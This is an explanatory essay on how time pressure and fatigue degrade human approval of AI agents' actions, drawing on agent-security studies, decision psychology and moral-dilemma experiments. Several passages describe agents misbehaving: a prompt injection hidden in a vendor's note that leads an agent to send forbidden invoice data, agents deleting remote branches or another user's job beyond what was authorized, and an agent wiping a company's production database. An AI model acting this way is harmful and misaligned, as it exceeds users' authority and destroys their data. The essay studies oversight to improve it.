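# Time pressure and human approval of AI agents' actions

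## What does a person who approves an AI agent's actions have to do, and why is there so little time?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Some of these actions can do damage, so many agents stop before a risky step and wait for a person to approve it. This stopping point is called an approval gate, and the person who decides is the approver. The approver is usually the user who set the task, such as a programmer, but a company can also send the requests to someone else.

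Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 and found that 15 had people approve actions during the run. Some of that work has since moved to automated reviewers, which are separate AI models that approve or block actions in a person's place. In August 2026, Anthropic made one the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for most individual and team subscribers (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Where a person still decides, the steps are the same as before.

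### One request, from proposal to decision

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a small, real request in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked a user for approval. The user wanted the word "hello" replaced with "replaced" in a file named foo, one folder up from the working folder. Codex wrote a shell command, a line of text that the computer runs as an instruction, and then stopped. The model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, carries out the actions that the text specifies and can therefore hold an action back until the user answers.

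Products differ in which actions need a person's approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one standard design, in which rules block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. Some products that Wang and colleagues examined interrupt the user at every command, while others, including Codex, interrupt mainly when an action would reach outside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the machine.

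The approver has to work out what the Codex command will do by reading it, because the prompt shows only the script. The command packs several instructions into one line. The first few tell the computer to halt at any error, check that the file exists, and print a message if it does not. The most important instruction is `sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo`, which changes every "hello" to "replaced" and overwrites the file. The last one searches the file for both words and prints the matching lines. Somebody who knows the shell can work out fairly quickly that the command changes one word in one file, but somebody who does not will see mostly punctuation.

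The approver must then compare that effect with the original request. Here the two match, but in other cases the comparison is the hard part. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One user told an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. An approver who understood both commands could still have approved them by forgetting how little the user had authorized.

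Finally, the person makes a decision, often with more options than yes or no. One option in the Codex prompt was to say yes and not be asked about `sed -i` again. That option also approves later edits to files that nobody has mentioned yet. Wang and colleagues found that remembered permissions of this kind are the most common way products reduce the number of prompts. Each time a person grants one, more actions can run without review.

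### What the prompt leaves out

The length of a command is a poor guide to how long a proper check would take. Zhong and colleagues point to `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Similarly, `cargo build` is the ordinary way to compile a program in the language Rust, but if the project depends on a malicious package, running the command can let that package read the user's login key and change their shell settings. The prompt shows none of this, so the approver would have to open the script or the package and read it.

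Products differ in how much they show the person approving an action. Wang and colleagues describe prompts that ask for permission with no context, while other products show previews that mark each changed line of a file. Most prompts in use consist of a raw command on a single line. According to its documentation, the approval dialog in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, shows the command and its arguments, the working folder, and the agent's identifier. These details identify the action but don't describe its result.

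Conventional approval prompts also leave out the agent's earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then requests permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would give the auditor data the user had ruled out. To see that, an approver must know what the user allowed, what is about to happen, and how the earlier steps connect the two, but a conventional prompt shows only part of what is about to happen.

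Supplying the missing information helps approvers but slows them down. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues with 80 volunteers, people who saw the full arguments, the original instruction and a log of earlier steps approved about a third of forbidden actions, compared with 55% for people who saw a conventional prompt. The fuller prompt also raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 39. With only 20 people per version of the prompt, the exact figures deserve little weight, but the direction is what one would expect. A better prompt can therefore make the shortage of time worse.

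### Where the hurry comes from

Time pressure means having, or feeling that one has, less time than a careful decision would take. It has four sources at an approval gate, and discussions of agents often conflate them.

The simplest source of time pressure is a hard deadline, which some approval gates have built in. In an example from Chat SDK's *Approvals*, a guide for developers, a request to approve a software release lapses after 24 hours. OpenClaw treats a request that times out as a denial. Both block the action if nobody answers, so a user who misses the deadline loses some work but doesn't let a harmful action through. Deadlines from outside the gate are probably more troublesome. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom said of having three hours to deliver a piece of work, "I'm not going to read anything."

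A growing queue also creates time pressure, even when no single request has a deadline. Requests arrive faster than the approver can answer them, and every minute spent on one delays all the others. Another interviewee said there was no way to go through them all.

Work also stops while the agent waits for approval, even if only one request is open and nothing is due. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that under the older default, which prompted for every file change and shell command, a user could not start a large task and walk away. One practitioner complained to Salerno and colleagues that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts the median stretch of work in Claude Code, from start to stop, at about 45 seconds, so half a minute of careful reading is long by comparison.

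The fourth source of time pressure is the approver's wish to return to other work, which prompts tend to interrupt. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who keeps three or four agent sessions open at once and does not "want to sit there and click approve all the time". This pressure would persist even if the agent lost nothing by waiting.

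A remedy for one of these four sources of time pressure can leave the others unchanged. A longer timeout doesn't help a person with forty requests waiting. A second approver shortens the queue, but each agent still idles while someone reads its request. Even if an agent can work on another part of its task while it waits, its user may be just as impatient to return to their own work.

Fatigue differs from time pressure in that it builds with repetition. An approver with a free afternoon, one agent and no deadline may still give the two-hundredth prompt less attention than the first. Fatigue can mean plain tiredness, and an interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues called the constant reading exhausting. It can also mean habituation, the fading of attention to a prompt that keeps recurring without consequence. A second interviewee had worried about permissions at first, noticed that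 the requests were all rather similar, and "stopped caring". In the survey that followed the interviews, a third of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, though people may well underreport this.

In daily use, hurry and fatigue occur together, and their effects can't be separated using an approval log. An experiment can separate them, but if it gives participants ten seconds per decision, it imitates a deadline. Its results may have little bearing on a person who has all day and has seen the same prompt two hundred times.

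### Why agents make it worse than earlier software did

Phones and web browsers have shown people consent prompts for years, with mixed results. Michael and Roesner (2026) note in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, drawing on earlier research, that users often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. Agents produce far more prompts. Wang and colleagues say a single task, such as reorganizing a program's login code, can trigger dozens, and Zhong and colleagues write of hundreds per session. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. They found no way to approve anything in advance in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode.

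An agent's requests also vary more than a phone app's. A phone app requests access to the camera or the contact list, and the user can decide once. An agent composes its commands as it works, so an earlier decision may not suit a new request, even one that looks similar.

Several agents can run at once without any increase in the number of people approving their actions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, argue that more agents produce more actions to oversee, and that procedures designed for the pace of human staff become overwhelmed.

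Finally, an approved command takes effect immediately, whereas permission to read a contact list does no harm until some program misuses the list. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and required only a single call to the cloud provider, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours. Nobody can review an action that fast while it is under way, and people can't count on repairing the damage afterwards. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of agents misusing files, and in 40% of those where the outcome was known, some or all of the loss was permanent. The share of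 all mishaps that cause permanent loss is presumably lower, because people are more likely to post about disasters than about near misses.

### How to count good and bad approvals

Four terms help describe how well a reviewer is doing. Prevalence is the share of all proposals that are harmful. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer blocks, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless proposals they block. Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without examining it closely enough to notice a reason to refuse.

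Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 5 of them are harmful, a prevalence of 0.5%. The table compares four imaginary approvers.

| Approver | Harmful blocked (of 5) | Harmless blocked (of 995) | Approval rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 5 | 0 | 99.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Catches all harm, slightly overcautious | 5 | 5 | 99.0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Reads nothing, refuses ten at random | 0 | 10 | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
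| Reads nothing, approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The second and third approvers both approve 99% of actions, but the second stops every harmful action and the third stops none. (Ten random refusals would miss all five harmful proposals about 95% of the time.) Overall accuracy is no better as a measure, because the second and fourth approvers each get 995 of 1,000 decisions right. The second approver's five errors are needless refusals, while the fourth's are harmful actions that went ahead.

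This is why Anthropic's figure for Claude Code, where users approve 97% of permission prompts, isn't enough to tell whether users read them. We would also need to know how common bad proposals are and which proposals make up the other 3%. The 0.5% in the table is not a measurement. The nearest real figure comes from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, in which an AI model judged 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions to be irreversible. But irreversible actions aren't necessarily bad. An email to a customer is irreversible and usually fine, while a reversible action can still do harm. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the proposals broke the user's rules, so a flawless approver would have approved 50%, and someone who approved 99% would have let through nearly all the violations.

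Whether an approval is a rubber stamp depends on how the approver reached the decision, whatever the outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) relays a warning from Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity that people who grow used to confirmation prompts begin to approve without scrutiny, and the approval step then no longer works as a check. The approver may have no way of noticing, because at the prevalence in the table, someone who approves everything unread is right 199 times out of 200.

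## How does a shorter decision time change a yes-or-no judgment?

An approver who does read the requests will still get some wrong and, within limits, will make more errors when deciding faster. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces its first demonstration in a choice task to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with the time they took. Later researchers found the same pattern in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants.

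People can make many more errors when they decide only slightly faster. *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset* describes an experiment in which 13 people made quick judgments about visual motion. When told to be accurate, they took 593 milliseconds on average and were wrong 2% of the time, compared with 498 milliseconds and 10% when told to be fast.

The trade-off also appears in work that takes minutes. Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, cite a study of laboratory staff who screen slides for abnormal cells with the help of an automated system. When the time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7 minutes, the false negative rate rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. Screening slides is closer to an approver's job than judging moving dots is, because screeners and approvers both look for occasional problems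 among many ordinary cases.

### How evidence adds up to a decision

The usual explanation is that people gather evidence bit by bit and stop when they have enough. Heitz describes a 1958 experiment in which people looked at lettered cards one at a time, taking as many as they needed, to work out which of several packs the cards came from. One pack might contain two P's for every Q, and another equal numbers. A chance run of P's can easily mislead someone who stops after three cards. It will rarely mislead someone who looks at thirty, but each extra card takes time.

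The drift-diffusion model is the best-known mathematical version of this idea. It represents a yes-or-no decision as a running total that moves between two thresholds, which for an approver would be "approve" and "refuse". Each detail the approver notices moves the total toward one of the thresholds, and the first threshold it reaches determines the decision. If the action is harmful, the details point toward refusal on average, but some can mislead, such as a familiar file name or a comment that makes a deletion look like tidying up. The total therefore moves unsteadily toward "refuse" and sometimes reaches "approve" first.

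Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, list four quantities that researchers estimate with models of this kind:

- The strength of the evidence, or drift rate, reflects how easily this person can tell the right answer from this material.
- The distance between the thresholds reflects caution.
- The starting point reflects what the person expects before looking.
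- The remaining time goes on taking in the screen and pressing the button, and has no effect on which answer wins.

Time pressure lowers both thresholds, bringing them closer to the middle, so a person needs less evidence to give either answer. Expecting requests to be safe moves the starting point toward "approve", so the person needs less evidence to approve.

### A worked example

Suppose the action is harmful. Put the "approve" threshold at +a and the "refuse" threshold at −a, and let the total start at x, where a positive x means a start nearer to "approve". The evidence pushes toward refusal with strength v, and the random noise has strength 1. The probability that the approver wrongly approves is then

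`P = (exp(2v(x + a)) − 1) / (exp(4va) − 1)`

This error formula comes from *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016), rewritten so that "approve" is the positive direction. The table sets v = 1 and compares wide thresholds (a = 1) with narrow ones (a = 0.3). It also includes harmless actions, assuming that their evidence points toward approval with the same strength.

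| Thresholds | Starting point | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions refused | Average time on a harmless action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Neutral | 12% | 12% | 0.76 |
| Narrow | Neutral | 35% | 35% | 0.09 |
| Wide | Halfway to "approve" | 36% | 3% | 0.44 |
| Narrow | Halfway to "approve" | 63% | 15% | 0.06 |

The numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of approvers. The times are in the model's own units, so 0.76 does not mean 0.76 seconds.

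With a neutral start, narrowing the thresholds cuts the decision time by almost nine tenths and roughly triples both kinds of error. The harm from a trusting start is harder to notice. It lets through about as many harmful actions as narrower thresholds do, but it also makes needless refusals rare and gets harmless requests approved faster. Nearly all requests are harmless, so the approver mostly sees the benefits. An approver who is both hurried and trusting approves 63% of harmful actions, compared with 50% if approvals were random.

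The trusting start may be reasonable if harmful requests are rare. In this model, each position of the total corresponds to a degree of belief. With v = 1, starting halfway to the wide "approve" threshold fits a belief that 73% of requests are harmless, and reaching that threshold means being 88% sure that the request is harmless. But in the earlier example, only 5 of 1,000 proposals were harmful, so an approver who knows this is 99.5% sure before reading anything. They start beyond the "approve" threshold and, by their own standard, have no reason to read.

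An approver in that position therefore has a reason to read only if they want to be more than 99.5% sure before approving. That standard is sensible when a wrong approval can delete a database and a wrong refusal wastes a minute. But it requires an "approve" threshold much farther out than the "refuse" threshold, and time pressure moves the "approve" threshold closer.

### Do real people behave like this?

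Trueblood and colleagues tested both effects on 37 students and 19 pathologists, who judged whether pictures of single white blood cells showed blast cells, a type associated with acute leukemia. In some rounds they had five seconds per picture and were told to be accurate, and in others they had one second and were told to be quick. In further rounds, a red dot sometimes appeared before the picture to signal a probable blast cell, and participants knew that it was right 65% of the time. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to the answers and found that the one-second limit lowered both groups' thresholds, while the red dot moved their starting points slightly toward "blast".

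The dot made people expect trouble, whereas approvers have reason to expect none. Evidence on how people judge when they expect nothing comes from studies of visual search, in which they look for a target such as a weapon in a picture of a suitcase. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people leaned strongly toward answering that there was nothing there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The shift was greater when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, and approvers often get no such feedback.

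Caruso and colleagues expected the shift to be larger under tight time limits but found no significant difference. They suggest that experiments with tight limits may also have used simpler pictures, which could hide an effect. For now, there is good evidence that haste and the expectation of safety each cause errors. The 63% figure for the two together was calculated, and this research doesn't confirm it.

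Haste may also weaken the evidence behind a judgment, an effect the worked example leaves out. *Vision for the blind* reports that several studies found that instructions to be quick lowered the strength of the evidence as well as the thresholds. But in *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks*, such instructions changed the thresholds but not the strength of the evidence, and in *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, they affected its strength only early in training. An approver who skims a command presumably takes in less from each line. If haste halved v in the worked example, an approver with narrow thresholds and a neutral start would approve 43% of harmful actions instead of 35%.

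Researchers infer a threshold from answers and response times, and they have to make many choices to do so. Dutilh and colleagues gave the same 14 data sets to 17 teams of specialists without telling them what the experimenters had changed between conditions. The teams used different methods and reached broadly similar conclusions, although their choices made some difference.

People can lower their thresholds even when they have no deadline. Heitz describes experiments that varied only the pause between one answer and the next question. When pauses are short, people get the most right answers per hour by deciding quickly and accepting more errors, and many participants shifted in that direction. A long queue of approval requests also leaves little pause, since the next request is already waiting when the approver finishes the last. But some of an approver's errors are much worse than others,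 and a high number of correct approvals per hour doesn't make up for approving an action that deletes a database.

### What people do as the deadline gets closer

The model describes haste as a single change, a lower standard of evidence. Experiments that recorded what people looked at show several changes.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, asked 16 students to choose among four gambles, each with four possible payoffs, for a chance to win up to $9.99. Boxes on the screen hid the payoffs and probabilities, and each box opened only while the mouse pointer was inside it, so the computer could record what students examined and for how long. With no time limit, students opened 35 boxes per decision and spent 0.67 seconds on each. With a 15-second limit, they opened about 17 and spent 0.49 seconds on each. They also gave slightly more of their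 time to the most likely outcome, 40% instead of 37%, and seemed to change their method, comparing all four gambles on one feature more often instead of studying one gamble at a time.

Ten students then did the same task with a limit of 25 seconds. They sped up and opened fewer boxes, but there was only weak evidence that they favored the most important ones, and none that they changed their method. Payne and colleagues suggest that people facing a deadline first speed up, then skip the less important information, and then change strategy. This order is plausible, but it was inferred from comparing two small groups under different limits, not from watching one person go through all three steps as time ran out.

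Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981), in *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior*, gave 36 people 8, 16 or 32 seconds to choose between two gambles. They concluded that people coped with time pressure by processing information faster and by filtering it. With 8 seconds, people spent more time looking at the size and likelihood of possible losses, and they made safer choices. With 32 seconds, they preferred to look at the possible gains.

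Later studies don't support a simple rule that haste makes people more careful, so it may not make approvers more careful either. In *Tempus fugit*, time pressure made people more averse to risk when they could only lose and had no effect when they could only gain. Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021) found that people under time pressure made more risky choices and chose less consistently. Dror, Busemeyer and Basola show that models of accumulating evidence predict that hurried people take more gambles when the risk is high and fewer when it is low. In the worked example with a neutral start, haste likewise increases both the harmful actions approved and the harmless ones refused. Unlike a gambler, an approver may not see the possible loss on the screen.

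Skipping some information can lead to better choices when time is short. Payne and colleagues programmed a computer to choose by ten rules and cut it off after a fixed number of steps. They scored the results on a scale where 0 meant choosing at random and 1 meant weighing every feature of every option with unlimited time. In one setting, the rule that weighed everything fell to 0.2 under the tightest limit, because the computer ran out of steps before it had checked all the options. A rule that started with the most important feature and eliminated options that fell short on it fell only from 0.69 to 0.56.

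An approver with ten seconds may therefore do better to check first whether the command deletes anything or sends anything out than to read it line by line and stop halfway. The analogy is limited because the gambles came with their probabilities, so anybody could tell which outcome mattered most. With a command like `cargo build`, an approver would not find the danger by reading the prompt in a different order.

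The time limit hurt the students' choices mainly in the first half of the session. With practice, they did about as well with 15 seconds as with no limit by the second half. But every problem they practiced on required a real choice. An approver gets most of their practice on harmless requests, where approving without reading works just as well as reading them.

### When there isn't time to read the request

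The drift-diffusion model applies to a narrow kind of decision. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists its assumptions, including that information arrives continuously, the decision has a single stage and the model's quantities stay constant over time. Approving an agent's action usually has several stages, and participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took far longer to do it than people take to judge cells or moving dots. The model also requires a right answer that evidence can point to, which a moral dilemma may not have. The model is better suited to explaining why haste and trust cause errors than to predicting how many an approver will make.

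An approver who has no time to read a request is no better at stopping harmful actions than harmless ones. Someone who spends one second on a request that takes ten seconds to read learns almost nothing from it, so v, the strength of the evidence, is effectively zero. The formula then reduces to (x + a) / 2a. An approver who starts halfway from neutral to the "approve" threshold approves 75% of requests, harmful and harmless alike, however far apart the thresholds are. A real person would probably not wait for random noise to settle the matter and would just approve, as they expected to. In both cases, the approver's prior expectation determines how likely approval is.

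Heitz warns that laboratory deadlines can also encourage guessing if they are too short, and describes an early theory that people either guess quickly or decide properly, so that the whole speed–accuracy trade-off comes from haste increasing the share of guesses. In an experiment on judging the lengths of rectangles, Swensson found guesses mixed in with real decisions. But after he set aside the likely guesses in a harder version of the task, accuracy still varied with the time people took. Haste can apparently produce both weaker judgments and more guesses. An approver's average accuracy would not show which of these was happening, although response times may give some indication.

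In *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task reveals multiple contributions*, Salinas, Scerra and colleagues (2014) describe urgent decisions as ranging from random to fully informed, depending on how long a person has to process what they see. Accuracy typically starts at chance, rises with processing time and then levels off. An approver who needs ten seconds to read a request may gain nothing from having two seconds instead of one, but a few more seconds could matter a great deal to an approver who has read it and is still comparing it with the user's instructions.

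### Limits to what more time can do

Long reviews have diminishing returns because the curve levels off. In the worked example with a neutral start, moving the thresholds from 1 to 2 raises the average decision time from 0.76 to 1.93 and lowers the share of harmful actions approved from 12% to 1.8%. Moving them from 2 to 3 adds a similar amount of time but lowers that share by only another 1.6 percentage points. Whether this further reduction justifies the extra time depends on the harm, and it may well do so for an action that could wipe out a company's backups.

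Real people may stop improving with more time long before they reach zero errors, and some don't improve at all. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* reports that 23 people with no medical training couldn't pick out abnormal mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, any better than chance, whether they had half a second or unlimited time. More time presumably wouldn't help an approver who can't read shell commands judge the `sed` line from Codex either.

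Taking longer to decide can also leave people worse off. In *When time is money*, a later pair of experiments, delay reduced what participants could expect to earn. Those told to aim for accuracy ended up with lower expected payoffs than those told to save effort. An approver who spends a minute on every request to read a file may likewise lose more through delay than they prevent by checking. The result is less relevant when one wrong approval could do more harm than all the waiting combined.

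Experts can be both fast and accurate. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* found that radiologists who saw chest X-rays for a fifth of a second classified them better than chance, but medical students did not. In the model, an expert gets stronger evidence from the same material. An expert approver (v = 3) with narrow thresholds and a neutral start approves 14% of harmful actions. An ordinary approver (v = 1) with wide thresholds approves 12%, but takes about ten times as long.

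Experts are still less accurate when they hurry. With v = 3 and wide thresholds, the same approver would let through only about 0.2%. In the experiment with blood cells, experienced pathologists given one second told the two kinds of cell apart much better than students given five seconds, scoring 2.50 against 1.45 on a scale where 0 means guessing. But the pathologists also lowered their thresholds under time pressure, as the students did. The radiologists also did better when they saw an X-ray for half a second rather than a fifth of a second.

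Experts decide quickly because they recognize what is in front of them. Somebody who has used the shell for twenty years may see at a glance that a command overwrites a file. But if the approval prompt shows only a script's name, they can't tell what the script contains any better than a beginner can, and their confidence may make them less likely to open it.

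## Do people judge moral dilemmas differently when they are rushed?

People make more errors when they judge blood cells in a hurry. Experimenters can't count errors in moral dilemmas, because people disagree about the right answer even when they have plenty of time. They can only test whether time pressure changes what people choose.

Most of these experiments use sacrificial dilemmas, invented cases in which harming one person would save several others. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five railway workers, and the only way to save them is to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger, although the death toll is the same. Approving of the sacrifice counts as a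 greater-good (consequentialist or utilitarian) answer, while rejecting it counts as a rule-keeping (deontological) answer because it respects a rule such as "do not kill".

### Why haste might favor rules

The best-known explanation of this pattern is the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process model of moral judgment. In this model, the thought of pushing a man to his death triggers a quick, effortless "no", which people sometimes override by reasoning more slowly and effortfully about the number of lives at stake. The thought of hitting a switch triggers a weaker reaction or none, so people have less to override. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017) explains that, on this view, people usually need deliberate thought to reach the greater-good answer.

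The model predicts that people who have no chance to reason will stick with their first reaction, so rushing them should produce more rule-keeping answers. The effect should be largest in what researchers call personal dilemmas, where someone uses bodily force on the victim, as in the footbridge case.

Some early support came from the finding that people tended to take longer to give greater-good answers to personal dilemmas. But people take longer over close calls whatever they answer, as the drift-diffusion model also predicts. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) describes work by Baron and others in which greater-good answers were no slower when a dilemma split people evenly. It also cites a meta-analysis of 26 experiments in which response time did not reliably predict the answer.

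Other evidence comes from comparing people who reason more with people who reason less. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reports eight studies that link reasoning to greater-good answers. This supports part of Greene's account, but people who reason a lot may differ from others in many ways. It doesn't tell us what the same person would say with less time, so we need experiments that control how long people have to answer.

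### The early experiments

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, gave 67 psychology students ten dilemmas. The students read each one for up to 35 seconds and were then asked whether the proposed action was morally right. Half had eight seconds to answer, and the other half had to wait three minutes before answering.

Time made a reliable difference only in personal dilemmas where the harm was the means of saving the others, such as throwing someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat. In those dilemmas, 52% of the hurried students' answers were "no", compared with 31% after the long wait. In a second experiment, with 80 students, Suter and Hertwig set no time limits but told one group to answer quickly and the other to deliberate. The quick group took about 4.5 seconds on average and answered "no" 50% of the time, compared with about 12 seconds and 32% for the other group.

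This is close to what Greene's model predicts, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The effect appeared in a category of only three dilemmas. The eight-second limit hardly constrained the students, who took less than three seconds on average. The difference may be due as much to the three-minute wait as to the time pressure.

Another group of 34 students spent three minutes on a distracting task and then answered intuitively. Of their answers, 31% were "no", the same as for students who had three minutes to think. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought explains this result. A simpler possibility is that the initial aversion fades after a few minutes, whether or not anybody reasons about the case.

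Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, suspected that some of those students had been deciding while they read. In their own experiment, with 189 students and 20 dilemmas, they scrolled the text up the screen so that nobody could read ahead. Hurried students had about 4.4 seconds to answer, plus two more after a prompt to respond immediately. Again, hurried students gave fewer greater-good answers.

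However, haste lowered the share of greater-good answers from 43% to 36% in dilemmas where someone deliberately harms the victim by bodily force, and from 54% to 39% in dilemmas with no bodily force, where the harm was only a side effect. This fits Greene's model badly, because the model implies that the fall should be larger where force is involved.

Cummins and Cummins also noticed that students gave fewer "yes" answers when rushed, even to dilemmas where most people normally say "yes" easily. Rushed students may have just said "no" by default. To test this, they had 65 students answer each dilemma twice, first within six seconds and then without rushing. Half of the students judged whether it was appropriate to take the action, and half judged whether it was appropriate to refuse, which made "yes" the rule-keeping answer for the second group.

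On the dilemmas that people found hardest, second answers moved toward the greater good, and the wording of the question made no significant difference. So a habit of saying "no" can't fully explain the shift. Across all the dilemmas, though, only the students judging a refusal moved toward the greater good, from 42% of answers to 47%. Those judging the action itself went from 46% to 45%. Reversing the question also doesn't rule out that hurried people prefer to leave things alone, because approving of a refusal still means doing nothing.

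Bago and De Neys (2019) also collected two answers, to find out where greater-good judgments come from. Participants first answered against a deadline while holding a pattern of dots in memory, then answered again without the deadline or the dots. Most of those who gave the greater-good answer the second time had also given it the first time. This counts against the view that people have to reason their way past an initial "no", which predicts that most of them would have first given the answer that follows the rule. The result fits a rival model by Gürçay and Baron, in which both answers come to mind at once and compete, and the choice between them depends on the person and the dilemma.

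### A larger experiment points the other way

Tinghög and colleagues tested how time affects moral judgments in 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The study used four dilemmas: the switch, the footbridge, the fumes and the lifeboat. The fumes dilemma involves diverting poisonous fumes from a hospital room with three patients to a room with one. In this version of the lifeboat dilemma, the person thrown overboard is injured and would die in any case.

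| Dilemma | Greater-good answers within 35 seconds | Greater-good answers after a 35-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| All four | 48.6% | 45.3% |

Overall, hurried people gave slightly more greater-good answers, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The footbridge result does not fit Greene's model well, because that dilemma is the standard example of a strong emotional "no", yet hurried people were more willing to push. This does not establish that haste makes people more willing to kill, because the lifeboat is also a personal dilemma and its result leaned the other way. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, so it would very likely have detected the effect that Suter and Hertwig reported, which was several times that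 size.

A limit of 35 seconds may be too long to make people feel rushed. Tinghög and colleagues tested whether time limits make people answer more intuitively, using a puzzle with two bowls of jellybeans. One bowl offers a 10% chance of drawing a colored bean, and the other offers 9% but contains more colored beans in total. With seven seconds to answer, 34% chose the worse bowl, compared with 18% of those who had to wait 20 seconds. This shows that a seven-second limit encourages snap answers to a simple puzzle, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a 35-second limit on responses to a hundred-word story.

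### Two meta-analyses with different verdicts

The experiments point in both directions, so the average across all of them should be more informative than any single result. Two recent meta-analyses computed this average. Both included experiments with time limits and experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection in other ways, such as giving people something to memorize while they judged, tiring them out beforehand or telling them to think carefully.

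One meta-analysis of 68 studies with 14,003 participants found an effect of g = 0.06 (the difference between groups in standard deviations) in the direction Greene predicted. This just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), and the author concludes that the results do not support Greene's model. In *Intuitive deontology?*, Fahrenwaldt, Olsen and colleagues (2025) gathered 731 effects from 139 studies and found "a significant but small effect" in favor of the model, with an odds ratio of 1.18.

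An odds ratio of 1.18 means that if reflective people gave rule-keeping answers 50% of the time, less reflective people would give them about 54% of the time. The table gives the same conversion for the 68-study meta-analysis, using a standard approximation.

| | 68-study meta-analysis | Fahrenwaldt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effects included | 109 | 731 |
| Result as published | g = 0.06 | odds ratio 1.18 |
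| Rule-keeping answers, starting from 50% | about 53% | about 54% |
| 95% confidence interval | 50% to 55% | 52% to 56% |

The two teams' estimates are nearly the same. Their conclusions differ mainly because Fahrenwaldt and colleagues had far more data, which narrowed their interval enough to exclude zero. The teams also drew on different sets of studies. The 68-study meta-analysis included only judgments about what one should do, not what participants would do themselves.

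Publication bias matters more than the difference between 53% and 54%. Researchers and journals may leave disappointing results unpublished, and the 68-study meta-analysis includes conspicuously few small studies with results against Greene's model. A common correction, which fills in the studies that seem to be missing, moves the average from 0.06 to −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Another correction gives −0.11, an effect in the opposite direction, but that method tends to overcorrect. The 54% from Fahrenwaldt and colleagues is uncorrected, so the right comparison is with the uncorrected 53%.

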